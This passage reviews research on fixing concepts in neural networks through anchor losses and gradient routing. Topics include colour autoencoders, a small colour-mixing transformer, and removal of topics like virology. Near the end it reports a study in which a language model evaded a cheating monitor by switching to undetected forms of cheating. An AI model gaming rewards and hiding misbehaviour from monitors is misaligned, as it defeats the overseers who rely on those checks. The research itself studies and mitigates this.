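The output after ablation is hard to predict because ablation acts before normalisation. Suppose pure red has the activation (0.997, 0.06, −0.04, 0.02). Ablation leaves (0, 0.06, −0.04, 0.02), which has length 0.075, and normalisation stretches it to (0, 0.80, −0.53, 0.27). The output now depends entirely on components that previously had almost no influence on it, and these can differ from one training run to the next. Suppression acts after normalisation, so the decoder receives the short vector unchanged.

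Fraser and Wielopolski also point out that ablation may leave traces. The ablated encoder produces unusually short vectors for red inputs before normalisation, so someone inspecting it could tell which inputs the deletion affected. They leave open whether this would help an attacker restore the concept.

### Concepts that need more than one direction

Hue is cyclic, so no single direction can represent it. In a further experiment, Fraser and Wielopolski used only the subspace loss, which drew vibrant colours into the first two of four coordinates without assigning each hue a position. They then removed both coordinates.

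| Colour | Error added by suppression | Error added by ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Lime | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| Cyan | 0.26 | 0.31 |
| Purple | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Black, grey and white | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Ablating the two coordinates damaged all the hues but left black, grey and white intact, so those two coordinates held hue and the others held brightness. The ablation worked without a repulsive loss because every hue was part of the concept to be removed, so neither end of an axis had to be preserved. For a language model, one could similarly reserve a few dimensions for a concept of unknown shape and search for it only within them.

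### Variation between training runs

The errors in these tables come from selected models. For the two main designs, the researchers discarded every run that another run matched or beat on all their criteria, which included reconstruction loss, anchor loss and R². They then chose the model with the highest R² from the 4 anchored models that remained, and did the same for the 22 isolated models. For ablation, they calculated R² with the cube of the similarity, which fitted better than the square.

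| Design and intervention | Mean R² | Standard deviation | Worst run | Selected run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored, suppression | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Isolated, ablation | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.98 |

Suppression worked predictably in every run. Ablation was much less reliable, and in the worst run the damage was almost unrelated to similarity to red. The selected models are the best of 60 on the same measure that the researchers report for them, so the averages better indicate what one new run would give. Choosing the best was practical here because a run took about a minute and a half or less on average, but pretraining a large language model 60 times to find a good seed would be impractical.

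R² also ignores the size of the errors. If an intervention raised every error by only a hundredth as much, R² would be the same, but red would still be almost perfectly visible. R² shows that the damage falls on the right colours, so the error for red itself is still needed to show that the damage is large.

Fraser and Wielopolski blamed the unreliable ablation on normalisation, which redistributes whatever remains of a deleted concept. They proposed replacing the deleted component with a well-chosen constant. Fraser later returned to the five-dimensional autoencoder and found that setting a target for the deleted concept fixed the variation between seeds. If the target is mid-grey, for example, red should become grey in every run, with the error of 1/4 derived above, instead of whatever colour its leftover components produce.

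## Fixing a concept in a transformer's residual stream

In the colour autoencoder, all information reached the decoder through one vector of four or five numbers, and the losses acted on that vector. A transformer has a residual-stream vector for every token after every layer. An equation of five tokens, such as "red + blue = purple", has 25 such vectors in a four-layer model, counting the embeddings. An anchor loss can act on all of these vectors or only some, and the concept may reach the output through any vector the loss leaves out.

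In *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts*, Fraser warns that a concept might bypass an intervention through the residual connections, or through attention from the tokens where it occurs. For example, to predict the answer after "=", the model has to copy information about both operands to that position. If attention does this in the first layer, suppressing "red" at the first token in the third layer comes too late. Attention could also write the copy along a different direction, and then suppressing the anchored direction at "=" would not remove it.

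### A small transformer that mixes colours

Fraser began testing anchor losses in transformers in 2026, with a four-layer model whose residual stream has 64 dimensions. Its design is a simplified version of the normalised transformer. Loshchilov, Hsieh and colleagues (2024), in *nGPT*, introduced this architecture, which keeps every hidden state at length 1. An ordinary layer adds its output to the stream, but a normalised one moves the state part of the way toward the output and rescales the result:

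h ← Norm(h + α(h_A − h))

Here h_A is the output of an attention or MLP block, also scaled to length 1. Norm divides a vector by its length, and α is a vector of learned step sizes, one for each coordinate. Suppose h = (1, 0) points along the anchor direction, the block's output is (0, 1), and α is 0.25 for both coordinates. The sum is (0.75, 0.25), which Norm rescales to (0.95, 0.32). The state still has a cosine of 0.95 with the anchor, so a concept placed in the embeddings tends to persist in later layers unless the blocks move it away.

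The fixed length matches the autoencoder's normalised activations, and the architecture is also practical for language models. Loshchilov and colleagues' models, with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, reached the same accuracy as ordinary transformers in 4 to 20 times fewer training steps, although each step took 60% to 80% longer with long texts. *Training nGPT* (2026) extends the design to newer hybrid models that combine transformer and Mamba-2 layers.

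Fraser's model learns from colour-mixing equations that use 216 colours, made from six levels each of red, green and blue. Each colour is a single token, so the model can learn that orange is close to red only from which colours mix to produce which others. In earlier runs without an anchor, a model with this vocabulary solved almost all the equations that Fraser had left out of training. Fraser also fitted a linear probe to the embeddings of 215 colours, used it to estimate the red, green and blue values of the remaining one, and repeated this for every colour. The estimates roughly reproduced the colour cube.

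### How much room 64 dimensions leave

The squares of a unit vector's coordinates add up to 1. With 64 coordinates, the average square is 1/64, so a typical coordinate has a size of 1/√64 = 0.125. The cosine between two random directions is typically the same size, which corresponds to an angle of about 83 degrees. Loshchilov and colleagues set the scale of their attention scores using the same fact, that the dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions has a variance of 1/d. In a five-dimensional autoencoder, the typical cosine is 1/√5 ≈ 0.45, or an angle of about 63 degrees.

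An arbitrary axis in the transformer therefore overlaps little with most concepts before any anchoring. Fraser found that the states of unanchored models were nearly perpendicular to every axis. Reserving one axis takes up 1.6% of the transformer's dimensions, compared with 20% in the five-dimensional autoencoder. Fraser chose the first axis, v = (1, 0, …, 0), for red.

### Labels on whole equations

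The labels imitate those one might get for ordinary text, such as "this paragraph is about protein synthesis". Each label marks a whole equation as "red" without identifying the token responsible. In the first experiments, only the first operand could trigger a label. Pure red in that position triggered one 8% of the time, and similar colours did so less often. About 0.12% of the training lines had a label. Pure red accounted for 31% of the labelled lines, and the ten reddest colours for 85%.

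The labelling formula from the autoencoder experiments reproduces all three figures when applied to the 216 colours. It gives the colour one step from pure red, with values (1, 0.2, 0), a 3.4% chance of a label. Of the lines that began with pure red, 92% had no label, and 69% of the labelled lines began with some other colour. These false labels were mild errors, however, because nearly all of them went to colours close to red.

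A label on a five-token line also doesn't determine which states the anchor loss should pull. Fraser and Wielopolski had suggested starting with a weak pull on every token of a labelled passage, and thought this might be enough because the method tolerates noisy labels. The transformer experiments tested that idea first.

### Pulling every position

Fraser preregistered each of the six anchored experiments by committing its method, hypotheses and success criteria to the project's version history before running it. Several hypotheses failed, and Fraser used the failures to design later experiments.

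Experiment 2.1.6 used the anchor loss alone, averaged over all positions. A probe could read red from the residual stream where Fraser intended, but the other colours had also moved toward the anchor. Judging from the equations, this happened because the second operand in a labelled line can be any colour, so over many lines the loss pulls all the colours toward the anchor, along with "+" and "=". The task loss does little to prevent a shift that all the states share. If every state had a component of 0.5 along v, the other 63 coordinates would still have a combined length of √(1 − 0.25) = 0.87 to represent the differences between colours. The model could then mix colours well even though the anchored direction no longer identified red.

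Experiment 2.1.7 tested two remedies, separately and together. One was the anti-subspace loss from the autoencoders, which pushes all states off the reserved axis. The other limited the anchor loss to the first operand, which requires knowing where the concept is and so would be unrealistic for ordinary text. Both helped, but limiting the anchor loss worked better, and combining the two gave some further improvement.

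Repulsion can separate red from the other tokens because they differ in how often they appear in labelled lines. The balance calculated for red in the autoencoder, with a share q of appearances labelled instead of 8%, puts a vector at a cosine of

c = qλ_a/(2λ_s)

where λ_a and λ_s are again the weights of the anchor and anti-subspace losses, and each labelled appearance gets the full pull. The embedding of "+" occurs in every line, so its q is 0.0012. Pure red has a label in 8% of its appearances as first operand but almost none as second operand, so its q is about 0.04. If λ_a is 25 times λ_s, red settles at a cosine of 0.5 and "+" at 0.015.

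This works less well after the embeddings. Attention lets the state at "+" depend on the token before it, so the model can represent "+ after red" differently from "+ after blue". About 8% of the lines that contain "+ after red" have a label, the same rate as for red itself, so repulsion can't separate "+ after red" from red based on how often each is labeled. This may be why the uniform pull aligned every position with the anchor whenever the first operand was red.

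In Experiment 2.1.8, Fraser varied the strength and duration of the repulsion. Keeping it strong for longer stopped the other colours from drifting toward the anchor and preserved the gap between them and red, which no earlier setting had done. It remained unclear whether alignment with v fell gradually from red, through colours like orange, to almost nothing for colours without red.

### Letting the loss choose the token

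For ordinary text, the loss would have to find the relevant tokens itself. Fraser's solution in Experiment 2.1.9 was to replace the average over positions with a soft minimum called mellowmax. Asadi and Littman (2016), in *An Alternative Softmax Operator for Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it as a way to combine the values of different actions. If ℓᵢ = 1 − cos(hᵢ, v) is the anchor loss at position i and the line has n positions, the pooled loss is

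L = −(1/k) ln[(1/n) Σᵢ exp(−kℓᵢ)]

where k sets how sharply it selects. Asadi and Littman show that the operator approaches the mean as k goes to zero and the minimum as k goes to infinity. They also derive its gradient, in which position i receives the weight

wᵢ = exp(−kℓᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−kℓⱼ)

The positions already closest to the anchor therefore get most of the pull. Suppose a labelled line contains the tokens "red", "+" and "blue", with losses of 0.2, 0.9 and 1.0. The table shows the effect of different values of k, chosen for illustration.

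| k | Pooled loss | Weight on "red" | Weight on "+" | Weight on "blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 | 0.70 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 0.63 | 51% | 26% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.41 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 20 | 0.25 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

For k = 5, the sum of the exponentials is 0.368 + 0.011 + 0.007 = 0.386. Their average over the three tokens is 0.129, and −ln(0.129)/5 = 0.41. The weight on "red" is 0.368/0.386 = 95%.

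Like the rule that Steerling-8B uses for labels on whole chunks, this turns a small lead for one token into a larger one. But the token that leads early may be the wrong one. Before training has aligned anything, the three tokens could easily have cosines of 0.125, 0 and −0.125. The first would then get 55% of the weight with k = 5 and 92% with k = 20. A very sharp minimum can therefore put most of the weight on a token that is ahead by chance, whereas a softer one leaves time for the repeated association between labels and red to take effect.

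The pooled loss now put most of the alignment with the anchor at the first operand in the embedding layer, even though Fraser had not specified that position. Colours without red were about as unaligned as in unanchored models. The alignment was also better graded, but it stayed graded in every run only with the softest pooling Fraser tried, which fits the concern about early commitment.

A loss could have passed this test by always selecting the first position. In Experiment 2.1.10, either operand could trigger the label, so always selecting the same position would have failed. The weights shifted to whichever operand was red on each line, and red stood out from other colours as clearly as in a comparison where the loss was given the operand to pull. This is the strongest result of the series because it shows that coarse labels can select a token without token-level information.

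Longer passages would make the selection harder. With k = 5, suppose one token in a passage of 200 has a loss of 0.2 and the others have a loss of 1.0. That token gets only 22% of the weight because the others outnumber it. Raising k to 10 increases its weight to 94%, but sharper pooling was less reliable in Fraser's runs. A concept such as formal tone, which many words express together, might also need a pull on more than one or two positions.

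The best position may also differ between layers. The first operand is a natural place to represent red in the embeddings, but by the last layer information about red has to be available at "=", where the model predicts the answer. Fraser notes that the loss should perhaps have favoured a different position in the deeper layers. If it keeps selecting the operand, it has little control over the direction that represents red at later positions.

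### Which settings were necessary

Many of the settings came from the autoencoder experiments, where the isolated design needed ten pairs of training steps and weights to schedule the anchor and the two repulsive losses. In Experiment 2.1.11, Fraser replaced schedules with constants and shortened training to see what the transformer needed, then searched over the anchor weight, the sharpness of the pooling and the total amount of repulsion.

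The anchor's schedule and half of the training epochs were unnecessary, but the repulsion schedule was needed, since constant repulsion with the same total strength lost the grading. The autoencoder calculation suggests why. With an anchor weight of 0.1, red could reach its axis in the autoencoder only once the repulsive weight had fallen to 0.004. If that weight were 0.1 for half of training and 0.004 for the rest, a constant weight with the same total would be 0.052, which would hold red at a cosine of 0.08. Colours with fewer labels would settle even lower, so the differences between them would be smaller than the typical overlap of 0.125 between random directions. These weights are illustrative, but they show why the strength of repulsion at the end of training matters more than the total.

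The relationship between alignment and a colour's similarity to red is still uncertain. Fraser scored it against a target based on the autoencoder results, in which damage from suppression grew with the square of that similarity. In the transformer, alignment looked more like a sigmoid, staying low for most colours and rising steeply near red. That could help with removing red alone, but a gradual curve would be better for weakening orange in proportion to its redness. Fraser did not pursue the question far, reasoning that the effect of an intervention matters more than the curve.

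### The cost in accuracy

The anchored models that Fraser compared with the unanchored baseline were all within two percentage points of its exact-match accuracy. Linear probes recovered the colour cube about as well as without anchoring, though this comparison was noisy. Fraser also searched for the anchoring strength at which accuracy begins to fall, and reports that the main experiments, which moved red to its intended place, stayed well below it.

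Two percentage points is a loose bound for a task the model solves almost perfectly. If the baseline were wrong on 2% of equations, a two-point drop in accuracy would double its errors. The task also leaves plenty of spare capacity, because a colour has only three independent values and the stream has 64 dimensions. A language model that needs most of its dimensions could reach the harmful point sooner, although a single concept would take up a much smaller share of them.

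### How far the colour language resembles text

Giving each colour its own token makes the task easier than it would be in text, because a probe can find the colour cube in the embeddings before any layer has run. Fraser noted this before the anchored experiments. Since ten colours account for 85% of the labels, training could satisfy much of the anchor loss by moving about ten embedding vectors. In a separate unanchored experiment, Fraser gave each colour a random four-letter name, such as "vsqv", with one token per letter. That model also learned to mix colours, and a probe could read the answer's colour values at the last layer. An anchor in such a model would have to act on a concept that no single token carries, which is closer to language.

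A concept can also have several written forms. Experiment 2.1.5, again without an anchor, used both colour names and hexadecimal codes such as "#f00" for red. When names and codes never appeared in the same equation, the model learned both tasks but represented a named colour as one unit and processed a code one channel at a time. Training on mixed equations taught it to combine names with codes, but the two representations stayed separate. An anchor trained on labels for the word "red" might therefore not move the representation of "#f00". The same could happen in a language model with other languages or paraphrases, so the labelled examples would need to cover the forms that matter.

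### Interventions still to be tested

When Fraser reported these results, he had anchored only one concept and had not yet intervened on its direction in a transformer. The experiments show that red's states lie near v, but not that the model relies on v to mix red. Fraser expects that removing the direction will reduce accuracy to near chance on equations involving red and leave the others unaffected.

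Fraser's further plans, set out in *SCA2* under the username z0u, include anchoring an abstract operation such as addition, comparing layers, and adding a second task in which the model judges whether a finished equation is true. This task would test whether suppression can stop a model from producing red equations while it still recognises correct ones. Fraser also hopes to compare anchoring with gradient routing, which fixes a concept's place by masking gradients instead of adding a loss.

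The plan depends on the claim that geometry can bound an intervention's side effects before anyone runs it. In the autoencoder, the predicted curve already underestimated the damage to orange and yellow. The normalised transformer adds a complication, because the angle between a state and v determines how much suppression removes, but not how later layers change what is left. If a state lies exactly along v, suppression leaves a vector of zeros. With equal step sizes, the next update then gives Norm(αh_A), so the new state depends entirely on the next block's output. If a small remainder is left, rescaling can enlarge it, much as normalisation did after weight ablation in the autoencoder.

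### Reservations about the approach

Some critics worry that using interpretability during training will push a model to hide its reasoning. Fraser answers in *Intervening on Sparse, Anchored Concepts* that the method adds no gradient against representing any concept and only suggests where to represent it. This is true of the anchor loss, but the anti-subspace loss also acts on red and is strongest early in training. It doesn't penalise red elsewhere in the stream, so a model could form a copy of red in another direction before the anchor takes over. The copy would weaken an intervention as concealment would, even though it wouldn't be deliberate.

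Fraser also replies to concerns about how much computation the method needs. The extra computation per step is small, but he acknowledges that the autoencoders needed long training for such a simple task. The transformer results ease this concern slightly, since half of the epochs were unnecessary. But they don't show whether anchoring a concept in a large model takes extra training, or how the computation grows with many anchors. Fraser expects that the attraction and repulsion added for each new concept will eventually make optimisation harder.

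Jesse Hoogland, who heads the research organisation Timaeus and once employed Fraser, recommended the project to a funder because he considers this kind of training important and neglected. His main reservation about the research was that Fraser might move from toy systems to small language models too late, and then to large ones too soon. He was also wary of going straight to a concept as abstract as deception. Fraser replied that a failure in a language model would be hard to interpret, because it could come from the method or from many other problems in training. He agreed to work on small models of natural language first, starting with sentiment, formality and refusal before trying a concept related to safety.

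## Localising concepts by masking gradients

*Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method that blocks some of the gradients from ordinary training, so that examples labelled with a concept can change only a chosen part of the network. Unlike an anchor loss, which adds its own gradients to the ordinary ones, gradient routing adds no loss. The network computes its output and loss as usual, but during the backward pass the method multiplies the gradient at chosen points by mask weights that depend on the example's label. A weight of 1 leaves the gradient unchanged, and a weight of 0 blocks it.

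### One step with two units

Suppose two hidden units receive the same input x, with h₁ = w₁x and h₂ = w₂x. The output is y = h₁ + h₂ and the loss is ½(y − 1)². If x = 1 and both weights are 0.2, then y = 0.4 and the gradient for each weight is y − 1 = −0.6. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary training raises both weights by 0.3. If the example's label routes it to the first unit, the mask sets the gradient for w₂ to zero, so only w₁ rises.

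| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output | Output without unit 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| One ordinary step | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| One routed step | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| Many routed steps | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

The network learns more slowly with routing here because only one weight can change, but it reaches the same output. Deleting the first unit then removes everything the network learned from the labelled examples, whereas the same deletion after ordinary training removes only half of it.

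### Splitting an autoencoder's code

Cloud and colleagues first tested the method on an autoencoder that compresses images of handwritten digits into 32 numbers. Gradients from images of 0 to 4 passed only through the top 16 numbers, and gradients from images of 5 to 9 only through the bottom 16. They also penalised the total size of the 32 numbers (an L1 penalty) and any correlation between the two halves. To see what the bottom half contained, they trained an extra decoder to rebuild every digit from that half alone, without letting its training change the encoding. The table gives this decoder's average error per pixel.

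| Training of the autoencoder | Error on 0–4 | Error on 5–9 |
|---|---|---|
| Routing and penalties | 0.32 | 0.08 |
| Penalties only | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| Routing only, with a separate decoder for each group | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Neither, trained on 5–9 only | 0.08 | 0.08 |

With routing and penalties, the bottom half held almost no information about the digits 0 to 4, and the extra decoder produced nearly the same blur for all of them. The last two rows show why routing alone wasn't enough. An autoencoder trained without 0s can still encode them, because the curves it learned from 6s and 8s also describe 0s. Masking controls which examples train a region, but it doesn't stop the region from representing other examples. The L1 penalty discourages features that a region's own digits don't need.

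Cloud and colleagues call this split "unnatural" and note that the clean result depended on their settings. When they split the channels of a 100-class image classifier the same way, the information separated but accuracy fell significantly. Brief follow-up tests suggested that the routing, not the penalty, caused the drop.

### One coordinate for "California"

In the experiment closest to fixing a direction in a residual stream, Cloud and colleagues trained a 20-layer language model with 303 million parameters from scratch on educational web pages. Wherever the next token was "California", they blocked the gradient on every coordinate of the residual stream except the first in layers 6 to 18. These positions could therefore train the weights in those layers only through the weights' output to the first coordinate.

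After training, the researchers ranked the whole vocabulary by how closely each token's output vector pointed along that coordinate. "California" came first, followed by two variants of it (one without the leading space and one cut short), then Oregon, Colorado, Texas, Florida and Arizona. Sacramento, Los and San also ranked near the top. No label had mentioned any of these other words. Changing the coordinate by a fixed amount after layer 10 also steered the model's writing. Four of five steered samples mention California, and none of the five unsteered samples do.

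Cloud and colleagues take the related words as evidence that routing a single token can gather a broader concept. This is useful if the aim is to collect everything about California from a narrow label. But it also suggests that the coordinate is not restricted to its concept, in the sense Shu and colleagues used for image models, since suppressing it would probably also disturb how the model handles Oregon and Texas. Further down, the list of 300 tokens includes "parsed", "timeout" and "villain", which have no obvious connection to California.

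The experiment tested steering but not suppression, so it doesn't rule out other copies of the concept in the model. The weights after layer 18 received ordinary gradients throughout training and could have learned to predict "California" from other coordinates. The labels were also perfect because the next token was the label, which would not be the case for a concept such as formal tone.

### Removing a topic after training

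Most work on gradient routing places a concept in a set of neurons so that developers can delete it later. Cloud and colleagues call their procedure Expand, Route, Ablate. They tested it on a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The 20% of stories that mentioned trees, forests or woodland counted as examples of the topic to remove. The researchers added 64 neurons to each of the first five layers, routed the topic to those neurons during training, and then deleted the added neurons.

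The strength of the mask depended on the token. For the tokens most specific to the topic, such as "tree", the original neurons in those layers had a mask weight of −0.75, which reversed their usual updates. Words that were only somewhat more common in tree stories, such as "bird", received a milder mask, and words like "room" were not masked. This avoided sending all of a story's ordinary language to the new neurons.

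The obvious alternative is data filtering, or training a new model without the labelled stories. When every tree story was labelled, the filtered model resisted later retraining best. But once some tree stories had no label, Expand, Route, Ablate raised the loss on the topic by more than filtering did. It also raised the loss on other stories, and this increase grew with the amount of routed data. For example, one ablated model that was asked to continue a story about a kind girl wrote of "a sad boy sitting bald man sitting heart empty".

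Some of the higher loss on the topic could come from a step in the wrong direction, if the original neurons learned to avoid the word "tree" instead of merely failing to learn it. The researchers' preliminary measurements are evidence against this, because the ablated model was worse than a filtered model at the topic's other words but slightly better at the routed ones.

They then scaled the method up to a model with 0.7 billion parameters, routing 20 tokens related to virology, such as "virus" and "genome", to 80 neurons in each of eight layers. The table shows the rise in loss right after they deleted these neurons, and again after they briefly trained the model on web text and then tried to restore the topic with two virology documents.

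| Text | After deletion | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Virology | +1.69 | +0.18 |
| Virology, without the 20 tokens | +1.64 | +0.17 |
| General web text | +1.94 | +0.03 |

Deleting these neurons, before any repair, hurt general text more than virology, so they had evidently become important for ordinary language as well. The selective effect appears only after the repair and is small, but it hardly changes when the 20 tokens are left out, so the method affected more than the words it routed.

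### Absorption

An unlabelled tree story trains every neuron in the usual way, but Cloud and colleagues propose that its content still mostly stays in the chosen region, an effect they call absorption. Labelled examples first create useful features in that region. These features then also help to predict similar unlabelled examples, which leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from.

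The two-unit example shows how this could work. After one routed step, the output is 0.7. An unlabelled copy of the same input then produces a gradient of −0.3 for both weights, so w₂ rises to 0.35 instead of the 0.5 it would have reached without the routed step. If routing has already brought the output to 1, the unlabelled copy leaves w₂ unchanged. But if the unlabelled copy comes first, w₂ rises to 0.5 and later routing does not lower it. If this is right, labels should matter most early in training.

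The region may also receive a larger share of each update. If the output is y = v₁h₁ + v₂h₂ and the outgoing weights v₁ and v₂ are 0.9 and 0.3, w₁ receives three times as much gradient as w₂ from every unlabelled example. If routing has strengthened v₁, unlabelled examples would therefore strengthen the same unit further.

A comparison with DEMix in the children's-story experiment supports absorption. DEMix, an older method, gives each domain its own MLPs and runs only one domain's MLPs at a time. An unlabelled tree story therefore passes through the general MLPs but not the tree MLPs, so absorption cannot occur. When any labels were missing, deleting the tree MLPs failed to remove the topic. This result is consistent with the absorption explanation, although DEMix also differs from routing in other ways.

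A small game gives further support with far fewer labels. An agent on a 5 × 5 grid could walk to a diamond or a ghost, and the trainers often could not tell which it had reached. The agent could see which squares they would check, and ordinary reward training taught it to approach ghosts on unchecked squares. Routing the known cases to separate diamond and ghost modules, then using only the diamond module, worked better than the feasible alternatives even when the trainers could check just 1% of the target squares.

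### Selective gradient masking

In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking (SGTM), and focused on how well it works when labels are wrong. Cloud and colleagues had earlier masked the gradients of activations. In the two-unit example, blocking the gradient at h₂ stops w₂ from learning, but the outgoing weight v₂ still receives a gradient of (y − 1)h₂, so part of the concept can leak into the second unit. It also stops the gradient from reaching earlier layers through h₂. SGTM instead computes all the gradients normally, then sets those of the protected weights, including the outgoing ones, to zero.

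The method reserves one attention head and 64 MLP neurons in every layer for the concept and sorts the training data into three groups:

| Data | Forward pass | Weights that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as having the concept | Normal | Reserved weights only |
| Unlabelled | Normal | All |
| Labelled as lacking the concept | Reserved weights set to zero | All others |

The last group trains the network to work without the reserved weights, which reduces the kind of damage seen in the virology model. Because it uses this group, SGTM needs some reliable negative labels, unlike the attractive part of an anchor loss. In the main experiments, 10% to 25% of the other text had negative labels.

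#### Missing and false labels

For a controlled test, Shilov and colleagues trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the concept to remove. They left a random share of the Spanish stories unlabelled. With filtering, the model quickly learned Spanish once even a few Spanish stories got through, while SGTM's loss on Spanish fell much more slowly. SGTM had a higher loss on English than filtering did. When 1% of the Spanish was unlabelled, SGTM's loss on English was about the same as the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

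To measure how much of the unlabelled Spanish ended up outside the reserved weights, the researchers trained ordinary models on all the English and various amounts of Spanish. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the SGTM model was trained on 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After ablation, its loss on Spanish matched that of an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, so they calculated the leakage as 965,000/144,000,000, or 0.7%. Leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled, and fell steadily as models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters. With filtering, leakage is 100% by definition.

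These figures may be too low. Ablation can make a model assign extremely small probabilities to some words, which raises the loss even if the model retains much of its knowledge. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other tests by retraining a single bias for each word, but not in the leakage measurements. Spanish is also an unusually easy concept to separate, since much of its vocabulary never occurs in English text.

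They also varied how many Spanish stories lacked labels and how many English stories were falsely labelled as Spanish. SGTM removed Spanish better than filtering at almost every combination, especially when 40% to 80% of the Spanish stories had labels. Filtering matched it only when all of them did. SGTM was usually worse at English, but the gap shrank as the labels got worse, partly because filtering discarded more mislabelled English stories.

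#### Where the updates go

Shilov and colleagues looked for absorption directly by measuring gradients in a model trained with perfect labels. They switched off masking, fed the model test stories, and divided the size of each weight group's gradient by the size of its weights. On this measure, Spanish stories mainly updated the reserved weights and English stories mainly updated the rest.

This is evidence for absorption but does not show how much occurs. A small group of weights can have a high relative gradient and still account for little of the learning. If the reserved weights have size 10 and gradient 0.1, and the others have size 100 and gradient 0.5, the relative gradients are 0.01 and 0.005, yet the others receive five times as much gradient. Adam also rescales gradients before updating the weights. Shilov and colleagues point out that the unreserved weights received updates of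 similar size from both languages, which is hard to reconcile with the low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the gradients matters as well as their size.

### The cost of isolating biology

The more realistic test used a 254-million-parameter model and English Wikipedia. An existing classifier assigned each article one topic, and Shilov and colleagues aimed to remove biology, which made up 3.7% of the tokens. Other articles also contain some biology, so the labels had errors without anyone adding them deliberately. A weak filter dropped only the biology articles, while a strict one also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science.

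To express the cost in computation, the researchers converted each loss to the amount of ordinary training that would reach it. A penalty of 5% means that an ordinary model would have needed 5% less computation to do as well. On biology itself, the penalty was 95% to 96% for the filters and 99% for SGTM, so all three removed most of what the model would have learned. They differed more in their side effects and in how long a determined user would need to restore biology by fine-tuning:

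| Method | Penalty on related topics | Penalty on general topics | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| SGTM | 38% | 5% | 350 |
| RMU | not reported | not reported | 50 |

RMU disrupts a concept in a finished model. Its short relearning time shows that the knowledge was still there, whereas SGTM resisted relearning as well as a model that had never seen the articles. To test whether SGTM was just a worse model that learned everything more slowly, Shilov and colleagues repeated the comparison with filtered models stopped early, at the same loss on general topics. SGTM still took about as long as the weakly filtered model. But its loss on biology fell faster at first, which suggests that some of the knowledge was only superficially gone.

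The filtered models' penalties are negative because they trained on more general text with the computation that filtering saved. SGTM's 5% is a more direct estimate of the penalty from masking. The original form of gradient routing did much worse in the same experiment, and its final loss was roughly equal to the weakly filtered model's loss after 20% of its training.

A larger problem is that the SGTM model barely learned biology, the subject it was supposed to store. Its penalty on biology was 85% even before the reserved weights were deleted, which defeats the purpose if the goal is to locate a concept and keep it. A looser version reserved 256 neurons per layer and let biology articles also update the embeddings and the MLPs' output weights. This cut the penalty to 30% before ablation, with almost no loss on other topics. After ablation, the penalty was 88%. The looser version learned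 biology better but isolated it less well, although the two versions differ in too many settings to show which change mattered.

### Larger models

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe et al., 2026) extended the approach to models with up to 5 billion parameters. Its method, GRAM, adds a small MLP to every layer for each of several topics, such as virology and cybersecurity. Text on a topic always updates that topic's MLPs but updates the shared weights only some of the time. If the probability of updating them is 0.5, for instance, half of the virology batches leave the shared weights unchanged. On general text, GRAM occasionally switches on a random topic's MLPs so that the model works with or without them.

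Across seven model sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM closely matched filtered models on the removed topics and stayed near an ordinary model on general text. On the removed topics, both GRAM and filtering fell further behind an ordinary model as the models grew. The two largest sizes had one run each, and all runs used complete and accurate labels.

In a separate test, Roland and colleagues removed half of the labels and kept every topic's MLPs active on the unlabelled text. They then measured what share of its training an ordinary model would need to match each method's loss on the removed topics. It was 60% for GRAM and 85% for filtering. Complete removal would give zero, but even filtering with complete labels does not reach that, because general text also teaches a model some of what it needs to predict a specialised paper. GRAM therefore has an advantage over filtering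 when labels are missing, but its removal is far from complete. Roland and colleagues attribute the advantage to absorption but acknowledge that they have not tested this directly.

Localising many concepts at once is harder. Cloud and colleagues suspected that naively routing large numbers of concepts to their own regions would lead to a high training loss. GRAM's results are somewhat encouraging. In a small model trained on children's stories, general performance on the same measure stayed at about 88% as the number of topics rose from 4 to 20. However, the topics shared a fixed amount of data, and 20 is still a small number.

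Two other methods change what the masks protect. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) isolates knowledge by its source instead of its topic. Its models averaged 0.560 on four benchmarks, against 0.555 for ordinary transformers of the same size, a difference well within the variation between runs. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) applies selective masking to mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. It freezes the attention layers and other shared weights, and lets hazardous text train only a set of removable experts. Hazardous and ordinary text both still update the router, so the router might carry some information about the concept after the experts are removed.

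#### Labels that miss a whole category

In most of these experiments, labels were missing at random. A keyword search misses the same kinds of passage every time, which could leave a whole part of the concept without labels. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested such gaps in reinforcement learning on already trained language models. The largest model they tested this way, with 8 billion parameters, solved arithmetic puzzles in code and could cheat in three ways, only one of which a monitor detected. Penalising the detected form taught the model to use an undetected form in about 26% of its answers. Routing the detected cases to a set of neurons and deleting those neurons after training brought all cheating close to zero.

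This is weaker evidence for absorption than it looks, because there was little unlabelled cheating to absorb. The undetected forms never became common during training, presumably because the detected one already earned the reward. In toy tasks with a much smaller model, undetected cheating continued throughout training, and deletion still greatly reduced it. Ward and colleagues distinguish two explanations for such cases. Unlabelled examples may produce smaller updates because the model already predicts them well, or a smaller share of each update may reach the weights that remain after deletion. They call only the second absorption, although Cloud and colleagues' original proposal relies largely on the first. When Ward and colleagues measured gradients in toy tasks, the two sets of neurons separated less strongly than Shilov and colleagues had found.

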